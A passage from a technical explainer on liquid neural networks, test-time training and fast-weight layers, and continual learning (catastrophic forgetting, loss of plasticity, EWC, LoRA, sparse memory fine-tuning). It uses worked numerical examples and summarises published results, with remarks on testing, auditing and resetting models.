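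The results for the NCP are less consistent. Chahine and colleagues describe this level of robustness in their abstract as "exclusive to liquid networks", but on the lawn the NCP succeeded in 23 flights and the LSTM in 25. The CfC's success may therefore depend on more than its time constants. Both liquid networks also had the sparse, worm-inspired wiring, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the neurons. The researchers selected one final model of each type, so 40 flights give a good estimate of how that model flies, but not of how much the result would vary if they retrained the network. They also compared only fairly small networks that could run on the drone, and none was a transformer.

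None of the networks took a gradient step during the flights, so the ability they showed was already in their weights. Chahine and colleagues describe τ as a fixed vector and attribute the robustness to training. They think the liquid neurons lead the convolutional network to pick out features that matter for the task, and that the form of the LTC equation helps the network respond to the chair instead of the background. Maps of the image areas that most affected each network support the first part of this explanation, because the liquid networks' maps were more focused on the target.

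If the networks kept learning after deployment, later flights at a new site should go better than earlier ones. The published success rates combine all 40 flights, so they can't show whether this happened. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues later trained liquid networks in a single simulated indoor scene and flew them outdoors on a real drone. This is further evidence that the networks are robust to new surroundings, but it isn't an independent replication, because four of the paper's five authors also worked on the 2023 study.

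### Liquid AI's language models

Hasani, Lechner, Rus and Alexander Amini later founded Liquid AI, which develops what it calls Liquid Foundation Models. In its own documents, the company describes something quite different from the large liquid networks that the name suggests.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers language models with 350 million to 8.3 billion weights, designed to run on phones and laptops. They are the "liquid-inspired" family that Razzaq and colleagues mention. Most of their layers are gated short convolutions, and the rest use attention. The smallest model has 10 convolution layers and the largest has 18, and both have six attention layers.

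For each token, a convolution layer starts with a vector h and uses trained weights to compute three more vectors from it, B, C and v. It then calculates

y = B × v

z = a weighted sum of y for the current token and the two before it

output = a trained linear map of C × z

where × multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Suppose one entry of v is 1, 2 and 3 for three successive tokens, the matching entries of B are 1, 0 and 1, and the weights in the sum are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then y is 1, 0 and 3, so z = 0.2 + 0 + 1.5 = 1.7. The zero in B has shut out the middle token. If C is 2 for the last token, the layer passes 3.4 to the linear map.

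The gates B and C depend on the input, as f does in an LTC, but the layer otherwise has little in common with an LTC. It has no differential equation, no time constant, and no state that fades gradually. A token drops out of the sum after two more tokens, and the attention layers handle anything further back. LSTMs also have input-dependent gates, so having them doesn't make a network liquid.

Liquid AI considered closer relatives of the LTC when designing LFM2. Its engineers ran an automated search over designs that included CfC and Liquid-S4 layers as well as Mamba. They trained the candidates, scored them on more than 50 evaluations and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. The search repeatedly selected short convolutions with a few attention layers. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, adding state-space or similar layers didn't improve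 overall quality within the same limits, and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. The CfC may still be a better choice for steering drones, but because LFM2 uses a different design, the drone results can't be used as evidence about it.

Later models keep the same basic design. *Introducing LFM2.5* describes the January 2026 generation as building on the LFM2 architecture, with initial training increased from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. In February, Liquid AI presented LFM2-24B-A2B as a scaled-up version of that architecture. AI Beat (2026) reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B, from May, again has 18 convolution layers and six attention layers.

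The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes an ordinary process of training and release. Liquid AI trains a model on text, fine-tunes it on examples and preferences, merges several versions and publishes the result. Users run it with standard software such as llama.cpp, which reads the weights and generates text without updating them. The models can still learn in context, like other LLMs, and users can fine-tune their own copies, which creates new versions. The report does not describe any weights that change while the model answers questions.

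*Faster Reasoning at the Edge* explains that small models can also lose earlier abilities during training, as they move from one subject to another, and that Liquid AI trained its small reasoning model in phases to avoid this. The need for this precaution suggests that convolution layers and gates do not make a network immune to forgetting.

### A robot that never resets

The distinction between state and weights is clearest when someone resets the state often. It is less clear when a robot's LTC runs for months without a reset. The weights have not changed since release, but the state has been updating in response to input for months.

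In the simplest case, a neuron has no connection to itself. If two copies of that neuron start in different states but receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/τ). With τ = 1 second, at most about two billionths of that difference remains after 20 seconds. The robot's behaviour would then depend almost entirely on what happened in the last 20 seconds or so, however long it had been running.

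Connections between neurons, or from a neuron back to itself, can make memories last much longer. Take a neuron with τ = 1, A = 1 and

f = 4σ(20x − 8 + I)

where σ is the sigmoid and I is the input. With no input, the neuron has two stable resting values, one close to 0 and one close to 0.8. If x is near 0, f is almost zero and x stays there. If x is near 0.8, f is almost 4, which is just enough to hold x at 0.8. An input of I = 10 lasting 0.2 seconds pushes x from 0 to above 0.3, and from there it climbs to 0.8 without further help. A strong negative input would bring it back down.

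This neuron satisfies all the conditions for the LTC's bounds, and its state stays between 0 and 1. Yet a single flash of light could switch it on, and it would still be on six months later. If the neuron controls how cautiously the robot moves, that flash would change the robot's behavior for all six months without changing its weights.

Whether to call this learning depends on the definition, but it differs from a weight change in several ways that matter for safety. A reset undoes it completely. The trained weights also determine which lasting states are possible, so the robot can switch between them but can't acquire new ones. The state can also hold very little information. The states of the lane-keeping NCP's 19 neurons, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 76 bytes, so an operator could record the entire state every second and restore any earlier one.

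Running for months without a reset still matters, because it takes the robot well beyond its training. The LTCs in the 2020 experiments trained on sequences of 32 inputs, and because of the vanishing gradient, training could do little to shape the effects of distant events. A neuron that stays on for months might do so by accident, because this behavior never affected the loss in training. Chahine and colleagues flew a CfC around a triangle of chairs and concluded that it could continue indefinitely, but they stopped after four laps. That result is encouraging for a drone on a short mission, but it is almost no evidence of how a robot will behave in its sixth month. A power cut could also reset the state and suddenly change how the robot behaves.

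### Testing a fixed function of the input history

If its weights are fixed, a liquid network's output depends only on its starting state, the inputs it has received since, and when they arrived. The LTC equation has no random term, although Quanta Magazine describes the signals between liquid neurons as probabilistic. Two copies with the same software, starting state and inputs will therefore give the same outputs, apart from tiny differences in how their hardware rounds numbers. This means a developer can replay a robot's log to reproduce a failure, and a test passed before release will give the same result a year later. If the weights have changed in the meantime, neither is guaranteed unless someone has saved the weights from each stage.

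The difficulty is the number of possible histories. A camera image can take vastly more than two values, but even an input with only two would have about four billion possible histories of 32 steps and about 10³⁰ of 100 steps.

Testers can avoid part of this problem because the past affects an LTC's next output only through its current state. They can set that state directly and see what the network does, instead of searching for a history that leads to a dangerous state. Dividing each of 19 neurons' ranges in half gives 524,288 combinations, few enough for a computer to try one example of each. Ten levels per neuron would give 10¹⁹, which is too many. Each state would also have to be tested with many different images, and some states may never occur in practice.

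Testers can also measure how much a network's history affects its behavior. They start two copies in different states and give both the same long recording. If the outputs soon match, short tests cover most of what the network will do on similar inputs. If the outputs stay different, the network has a lasting memory, like the neuron that switched on in March, and the testers need to repeat their safety tests from each state it can settle into. A match on one recording doesn't guarantee a match on another, since a rare input missing from the first could still put the network into a different lasting state.

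## Layers that update part of their weights while reading

A liquid network stores what it has read in its hidden state, and its weights stay fixed. Some other networks store it in a subset of their weights, called fast weights, which they update as they read. Training sets the rule for these updates, and the other "slow" weights stay as they were at release. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the 1980s in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Researchers now use it mainly to let language models read very long texts with less computation.

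### The delta rule

Suppose a layer has to remember pairs of vectors. Each pair has a key k, which will later serve as a cue, and a value v, which the layer should return when it meets that cue. The simplest fast weights are a matrix W, and the layer's recall for k is Wk. When a new pair arrives, the delta rule corrects W:

new W = W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

The term Wk − v is the recall error, and multiplying it by kᵀ applies the correction to the entries of W that k uses. The update is one gradient step on the loss ½‖Wk − v‖² with learning rate η.

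With weights W = (0, 0), key k = (1, 0), value v = 2 and learning rate η = 0.5, recall starts at 0. The error is therefore −2, and W becomes (0, 0) − 0.5 × (−2) × (1, 0) = (1, 0), which raises recall to 1. If the same pair appears again, the error is −1, W becomes (1.5, 0) and recall rises to 1.5. Each repetition halves the remaining error. The key (0, 1) uses only the second entry of W, so the layer could store another value there without changing what it recalls for (1, 0), but keys that overlap interfere with each other.

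A cruder rule leaves out the recall term and adds ηvkᵀ every time. In the example, recall would go from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, overshooting the correct value, because the step size no longer depends on what W already stores. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, warn that purely additive updates overfill the memory when the text is long.

### Fast weights and attention

A transformer's attention layers also use keys and values, but they keep all of them. For each new token, the layer compares a query vector with every stored key and returns a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. After reading the pair above once, an attention layer with no other pairs stored would return exactly 2.

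The list of keys and values grows with the text. At token 128,000, full attention has to compare the query with about 128,000 keys, while a layer with fast weights does the same amount of computation as it did at the first token. Over a whole text, total computation grows with the square of the length for full attention, but only in proportion to the length for fast weights.

| | Full attention | Fast weights |
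|---|---|---|
| What the layer stores | Every key and value | A fixed number of weights |
| Cost of each new token | Grows with the text | Constant |
| Recall of exact details | Nearly lossless | Poor in long texts |
| What an auditor can inspect | Which tokens the layer drew on | Weights that mix the effects of many tokens |

The stored vectors in an attention layer aren't readable text either, but each one belongs to a known token, while fast weights have no such link. Two readings of the value 2 gave W = (1.5, 0), and one reading of the value 3 would give the same result, so nobody could work out from W alone what the layer had read. An auditor's best resource is the text itself, if the operator has kept it. Running the model on it again reproduces the fast weights, apart from small rounding differences.

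### TTT layers and the two training loops

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built complete language models around this idea. In their TTT layers (TTT stands for test-time training), the hidden state is itself a small model f with weights W. It is either a single matrix (TTT-Linear) or a two-layer network (TTT-MLP). To read a token x, the layer takes a gradient step on the loss

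‖f(θ_K x) − θ_V x‖²

and then outputs f(θ_Q x). The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q turn the token into a key, a value and a query. With a single matrix as f and a step after every token, this is the delta rule.

These models have two training loops. The inner loop changes W while the model reads, both in training and after release. The outer loop runs only in training and adjusts θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q, the starting value of W, the function that sets the learning rate, and the rest of the network, so that the model predicts text well when the inner loop runs.

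In the small example, suppose the outer loop's goal is a recall of 2 after one reading. Recall after one reading is 2η, so the outer loss is ½(2η − 2)², and its slope at η = 0.5 is −2. An outer step with a rate of 0.1 raises η to 0.7, which increases recall after one reading from 1 to 1.4. The outer loop has improved how the layer learns without storing the pair. It stops after release, so the learning rule is then fixed, like the weights of an ordinary model. Sun and colleagues therefore describe W as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter".

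The experiments compared TTT models with a transformer and Mamba, at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear did about as well as both. With 8,000, both kinds of TTT layer predicted text better than Mamba for the same amount of computation. In tests with up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving with extra text after about 16,000, while the TTT models' predictions continued to improve.

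Speed was the main difficulty. Each gradient step depends on the one before, so a chip can't compute them all at once. Sun and colleagues therefore calculated the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same W. Larger batches ran faster but gave worse predictions. At the extreme, a single-matrix layer that calculates every gradient from a starting W of zero is equivalent to linear attention, an older method that uses the additive rule. Changing from one batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change. TTT-MLP did better in long contexts, but moving its larger state in and out of the chip's memory was slow.

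### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Behrouz and colleagues, at Google Research, kept the recall loss but gave the network more control over what it stores. The memory in their Titans models is a small network with weights W, and it changes in two steps:

new S = βS − η × gradient

new W = (1 − α)W + new S

The gradient is large when the memory's recall is far from the correct value, and the paper calls this surprise. S carries over part of the previous correction, as momentum does in ordinary training, so a surprising passage affects the memory for longer than one token. The factor α makes older content fade. The slow weights compute new values of α, β and η for each token.

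With η = 0.5, β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first reading of the pair from the earlier example still gives a recall of 1. On the second reading, the new correction is 0.5 and half of the previous one adds 0.5. Recall becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, compared with 1.5 under the delta rule. If the subject then changes, the network can set β to 0, and a token with an unrelated key lowers recall to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. Setting α to 1 would erase the old memory at once, so a Titans model can clear its memory in the middle of a text without any action by the operator.

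Titans combines this memory with attention over recent text and a set of learned vectors that stay fixed after training. Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million weights. They report that Titans beat transformers with the same context window and could handle more than two million tokens in needle-in-a-haystack tests, where the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. These results need independent confirmation. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, found them hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

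### Nested Learning and HOPE

In Titans and TTT layers, the text changes the memory but not the matrices that produce keys and values. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of data. A TTT layer has two levels, the inner and outer loops, and the paper argues that adding more levels could make continual learning more effective.

HOPE, its example model, has two main parts. The first modifies its own learning rule. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts HOPE to images, describes five connected memories that store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the model retains. All five change as context accumulates. In the small example, η could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 by the middle of a document without any outer training, so the first half would affect how strongly the second half changed the model. The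 second part is a series of memory modules that update at different frequencies, and the slower ones hold information for longer. Tandon and colleagues place HOPE in the same family as TTT layers and Titans because its core objective is also to predict values from keys.

Letting a layer control its own learning rate can make it unstable. With η = 2.5, recall in the small example would go from 0 to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, moving further from 2 each time. *VisionHOPE* reports that the unrestricted self-modifying update had a stability problem in image models, and it limits the step size to prevent this. *Nested Learning* describes HOPE's results in language modelling, continual learning and long-context reasoning as promising.

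Even in HOPE, training sets the starting contents of the memories and the equations that change them. But the learning rate can change as HOPE reads, so a tester who measures it at the start of a document can't assume it will be the same at the end.

### End-to-End TTT

A memory that recalls its values accurately doesn't necessarily help a model predict text. In December 2025, Tandon and colleagues replaced the recall loss with the next-token prediction loss normally used to train language models. Their model predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and takes a gradient step to reduce the error.

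The step changes only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the ordinary networks that follow the attention layers, and only in the last quarter of the model's blocks. It happens about once every 1,000 tokens. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so anything the model uses from further back has to come through the fast weights. Each updated block also contains a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release.

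The outer loop trains the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the inner updates rather than before them. In a test on a simplified model without attention, taking gradient steps barely improved the predictions of a model with ordinary training, while a model trained with the outer loop did almost as well as one with full attention. Developers therefore can't count on getting the same benefit by adding gradient steps to an existing model.

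The largest models had three billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues tested them on books, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and compared them with six alternatives, including full attention, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, a refined version of the delta rule. End-to-End TTT had a slightly lower prediction error than full attention and kept this advantage as the context grew, while the other methods fell behind. At 128,000 tokens, End-to-End TTT processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

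The new loss seems to have contributed more than the updates alone. In models with 760 million weights, the average error was 2.827 without updates, 2.818 with the recall loss and 2.805 with the full method. However, most of the advantage over full attention came early in the text, and some of it appeared before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights do better there because they only have to suit the next 1,000 tokens rather than the whole document. Near the end of the context, the two models were almost equal.

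The method did badly at exact recall. When the team hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and End-to-End TTT only 6%. Its attention window covers about 6% of a text that long, and a model with the same window and no updates scored 7%. So End-to-End TTT probably found the key only when it was within the window. A design with the recall loss, which Tandon and colleagues consider similar to Titans, scored 1%. That is another reason to be cautious about retrieval across two million tokens, although the model and test were different from those in the Titans paper. Poor recall also means that asking such a model what it has read is an unreliable way to find out what changed its weights.

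Training is slower too, because the outer loop has to compute gradients through the inner gradient steps. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, where most pre-training is done, it took 3.4 times as long as with full attention.

The model also trains on its own output, taking a gradient step on each batch of about 1,000 tokens it writes. In one test, it continued 512 book passages for 8,000 tokens each, and another language model scored the results. The scores were better than those for full attention, and the researchers thought the 20 or so samples they inspected looked reasonable. This is limited evidence of how the model would behave if it wrote for days.

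### Adding fast weights to existing models

End-to-End TTT needs special training from an early stage, so trying it on a large model takes a lot of compute. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds fast weights to existing models. It updates the last matrix in selected MLPs while the model reads and keeps all other weights fixed. This requires no new layers, but the model needs further training to make use of the updates.

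The key is the set of values entering that matrix, and the target is a learned mixture of nearby tokens, including the ones that follow. If a document contains "the code is 7412", storing what came after "is" helps the model when the phrase appears again, while storing "is" itself does not. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. They use the additive rule for the update, so a computer can calculate the contributions in parallel and then sum them. The update runs on chunks of text, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

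In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens, once with In-Place TTT and once without. They tested both versions on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and other tasks in long texts.

| Context length (tokens) | 4k | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fast weights | **96.6%** | 92.1% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 41.7% |
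| With In-Place TTT | 96.1% | **92.7%** | **78.7%** | **77.0%** | **43.9%** |

At 64,000 tokens, the gain was 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 for Qwen3-14B, but the Qwen3 gain fell to 1.2 when the versions with and without the method both used a standard technique for extending the context window. In tests, the method caused almost no slowdown and used almost no extra memory. These improvements are useful, but the method still relies on attention. At 256,000 tokens, twice the longest context in training, both versions failed more than half the time.

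*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, June 2026) changed both what the fast weights store and how they store it. Its method, TTT-NTP, uses the model's own hidden state at the next position as the target, instead of a mixture of nearby tokens. When the model is in use, the method makes a single update instead of adding up small corrections. It reads the prompt once, solves for the change that best fits up to the last 8,192 tokens, with a penalty for large changes, and applies that change before the model answers.

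On RULER with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, TTT-NTP improved the average score of all four models tested by 2.9 to 4.1 points. In-Place TTT lowered all four scores by 1.7 to 8.5 points relative to the released versions. Ouyang and colleagues gave each model only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens of further training, far fewer than the 35 billion in the original experiment, so their results don't refute the earlier ones. For three of the four models, the same further training without fast weights also lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, so the drop came largely from the extra training.

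The comparison also changes the target and the final update at once. In a separate test that varied only the target, the advantage was about five points or more at every length, which supports the main claim. On questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 25.6% to 31.2%, or about 12 more correct answers out of 215.

When Ouyang and colleagues replaced their final calculation with a single additive update over the whole prompt, Llama's average RULER score dropped from 59.7% to 12.6%. The released model scored 55.8%. Common patterns in the text dominated the update and ruined the output. The slow weights were the same in both cases, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

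### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Test-time training can also change a model over thousands of attempts at one problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single scientific or engineering task, making behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. The method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each round, the model writes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and a gradient step changes a small set of added weights. A run of 50 rounds makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

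Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, but TTT-Discover is meant to find a single excellent answer, so it weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward. With β = 1, an attempt with a reward of 2 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a reward of 1. With β = 3, it gets about 20 times the weight. The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions, but reserves some attempts for less explored ones.

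Yuksekgonul and colleagues report new records on almost every problem they tried, though the margins vary widely. Their program for a calculation on Nvidia's A100 chip ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, they lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a past programming contest, their score of 567,062 beat the best human score by 65 points.

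The solution is the lasting product, and the altered model is only a way to find it. The model can do badly on average as long as it succeeds once. Oversight is easier when people can check the solution independently, for example by timing a program or verifying a bound, because they don't have to trust the model that produced it. People have no comparable check for tasks such as advising a patient.

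### When the updates disappear and when they stay

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts changes after release by how long they last. In its ordering, revised answers last only for the task, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to the surrounding software accumulate indefinitely. Most of the methods in this section make test-time updates that last for a session.

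| Method | What changes in use | How often | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small model inside each layer | Every 16 tokens | One text |
| Titans | A memory network | Every token | One text, with gradual forgetting |
| HOPE | Memories and their learning rules | At several different rates | Longest in the slowest modules |
| End-to-End TTT | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | About every 1,000 tokens | One text |
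| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of selected MLPs | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | One document |
| TTT-NTP | The same matrices | Once per prompt | One answer |
| TTT-Discover | A small set of added weights | Every 512 attempts | One problem |

Tandon and colleagues present their method as a form of continual learning. That description is fair within one long text, where the model accumulates information as it reads and uses a fixed MLP to protect earlier abilities. But the model discards its fast weights after each text and starts the next from the same initial weights, so it doesn't learn continually after deployment in the usual sense.

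For a developer, such a model is much like a liquid network that someone resets regularly. The slow weights, the starting fast weights and the text together determine the probabilities of its outputs, so a test before release still applies to each new session. But its state is much larger. An End-to-End TTT model with 760 million weights rewrites about 88 million of them, while the lane-keeping network had 19 neurons. Testers can't test a representative set of states directly, so they have to give the model many long texts and see how it behaves afterwards. A reset also comes too late to prevent problems during the session, for instance if a document has made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

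Operators may still want to keep the fast weights. Tandon and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot that trained on its own video stream improved much more when nobody reset it. But if an operator keeps W = (1.5, 0) from one user's text, the next user's session starts with a recall of 1.5 for a pair that user never supplied. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights between documents to prevent such leaks. Separate copies for each user would also prevent them, but the copies would diverge.

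Keeping the updates also takes a model outside the conditions that the outer loop prepared it for. End-to-End TTT trained on texts of at most 128,000 tokens and started each one from the same weights. Its experiments don't show whether the method still works well after ten million tokens. The In-Place TTT update is riskier because it has no forgetting term. Under the additive rule, reading the small example's pair 100 times would produce a recall of 100 instead of 2.

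Removing one document's influence later would be difficult, because the change it made to the weights also affected how the model processed everything it read afterwards. Subtracting that change would not undo those later effects. The reliable method is to restore a checkpoint from before the model read the document and rerun the model on all the later texts, so the operator must have saved both the checkpoint and the texts.

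## Learning that persists: forgetting and lost plasticity

Most fast-weight methods discard their updates at the end of a text or task. A model that continued learning after release would have to keep them, so each update would start from weights already changed by earlier updates. This causes two separate problems. New learning can erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After long training on changing data, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

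### How new learning overwrites old

The two-number memory that uses the delta rule is enough to produce forgetting. Two readings of a pair with key (1, 0) and value 2 left its weights at (1.5, 0). Suppose nobody resets them, and a new pair arrives with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 0. The keys overlap because both use the first weight. Recall for the new key is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.9, which is 0.9 too high, so with η = 0.5 the rule gives

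new W = (1.5, 0) − 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.23, −0.36)

Recall of the first item has fallen from 1.5 to 1.23, although its correct value is still 2. If the new pair keeps arriving, the weights settle at (0.96, −0.72). The memory then recalls the new item perfectly and the old one as 0.96, less than half its correct value.

The memory has room for both pairs, since weights of (2, −1.5) would give exactly 2 for the first key and 0 for the second. Training on the new pair alone doesn't find these weights, because its loss doesn't depend on how well the memory recalls the old pair.

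Large networks also forget, since many of their weights serve several purposes at once. A survey by Hou and colleagues describes a study in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Another study in the survey found that part of the measured decline was recoverable, because the models still had the underlying knowledge but no longer handled the task format well. Sequential training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

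### When a network stops learning

The two-number memory forgets, but it can't lose plasticity. With keys of length 1 and η = 0.5, each time it reads a pair, its error on that pair halves, no matter what the memory read before.

Deep networks can lose plasticity because their neurons are nonlinear. One common type of neuron outputs wx when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If x is always positive and a training step changes w to −1, the neuron outputs 0 for every input. A slightly different w would still give 0, so the gradient is zero and later examples can't change w, which prevents both forgetting and learning.

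Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for this effect over long sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They built the first sequence from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each task, they trained a network on 1,200 images to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, and tested it on 200 others. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden neurons, and some did worse.

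The second experiment used CIFAR-100, another set of images, and added five categories at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old categories too, so forgetting could not explain a decline. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network they retrained from scratch at every stage. The network that kept learning was more accurate at first, began to fall behind after 40 categories, and finished with 5% lower accuracy.

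The decline was most dramatic in a simulated ant-like robot trained to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every two million time steps, the standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, performance collapsed after rising for about three million steps. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. A learner can therefore lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment, because its own changing behaviour also changes the data it receives.

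In these networks, many neurons had stopped responding and others had become too similar to each other. To fix this, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which replaces a few of the least useful neurons during training. It scores each neuron by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time. It then gives the lowest-scoring neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new neuron doesn't affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. A grace period protects it from immediate replacement. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, which had 512 neurons, the method replaced about one neuron every 200 updates.

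Continual backpropagation kept the image networks learning well throughout and largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt. L2 regularization, a simpler method that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, also helped in many cases. Some popular training techniques worsened the loss of plasticity, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

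Continual backpropagation does not cure forgetting. The ImageNet scores measured only the current task, and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old data. Dohare and colleagues also did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. They note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, so it is unclear how soon a deployed language model would lose plasticity. If it did, its developer would have more trouble correcting it through further training, which also requires plasticity.

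### Remedies for forgetting and their costs

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small memory, reading the old pair once more moves the weights from (1.23, −0.36) to (1.615, −0.36). Continuing to alternate between the old and new pairs brings them to (2, −1.5), where both answers are correct.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) object in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the data stored for rehearsal grows in proportion to the number of tasks. In practice, a small sample may be enough. Hou and colleagues describe work in which language models with up to 10 billion weights trained on new text mixed with a little of the old and lost almost none of their earlier performance. Rehearsal suits a developer that updates its model in batches. It is harder for a product that learns from its users, because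 the operator would have to keep their data. A company that adapts someone else's model may not have the original training data at all.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a way to protect old tasks without storing their data. When the network moves from task A to task B, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

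- L_B is the ordinary loss on task B.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A.
- Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters to task A. It comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information, which near a minimum measures how sharply the loss on task A curves as the weight changes.
- λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that task A needs. In the small memory, the old pair depends only on the first weight, so F = (1, 0). The first weight stays at 1.5, the second is free to move, and training settles at (1.5, −1.125). Recall of the old item is still 1.5, and recall of the new one is 0, as it should be. If both springs had the same stiffness, with F = (1, 1) and λ = 1, the weights would settle at (1.23, −0.36). Recall of the old item would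 then fall to 1.23, and recall of the new one would be 0.45 instead of 0.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern when a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. Pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength reduced forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task, while EWC let it learn many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, capping the score for each game at 1, which represented human-level play. The total score never rose above 1 without EWC, but agents using it learned several games, helped by short-term replay and a few weights reserved for each game.

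EWC needs two extra numbers for every weight, or 16 billion for a model with eight billion weights. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) explains that a longer sequence of tasks requires either another such set for each task or a way to merge the penalties. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) says that the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that later work has questioned its use for more. EWC also requires knowing when one task ends and another begins, which is rarely obvious in a stream of user conversations. The penalties don't add capacity, either. Two weights can store two pairs exactly, but in general storing a third pair will disturb at least one of them.

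Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the released model exactly, but once a developer has merged it into W, restoring that model requires a saved copy.

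An adapter's small size also limits what it can learn. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but would hardly turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. While the adapter is active, it can disrupt old abilities, because W + BA processes every input, not just those related to what the adapter learned.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to confine each lesson to a few weights. They replaced an ordinary network in the middle of a language model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots with trainable contents. For each token, each of the layer's four heads looks up the 32 best-matching slots. Two unrelated facts will therefore use mostly different slots, much like the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the small memory.

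Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training those still causes forgetting. The method therefore scores each slot by

(share of lookups in the current batch) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

where N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and n is how many of them use the slot. Search engines use the same idea, called TF-IDF, to find the words that set a document apart. With N = 1,000, a slot that 900 background batches use gets a factor of about 0.1, and a slot that none of them use gets 6.9. The method then updates only the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

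In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating at most 500 slots at a time. Lin and colleagues then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions.

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

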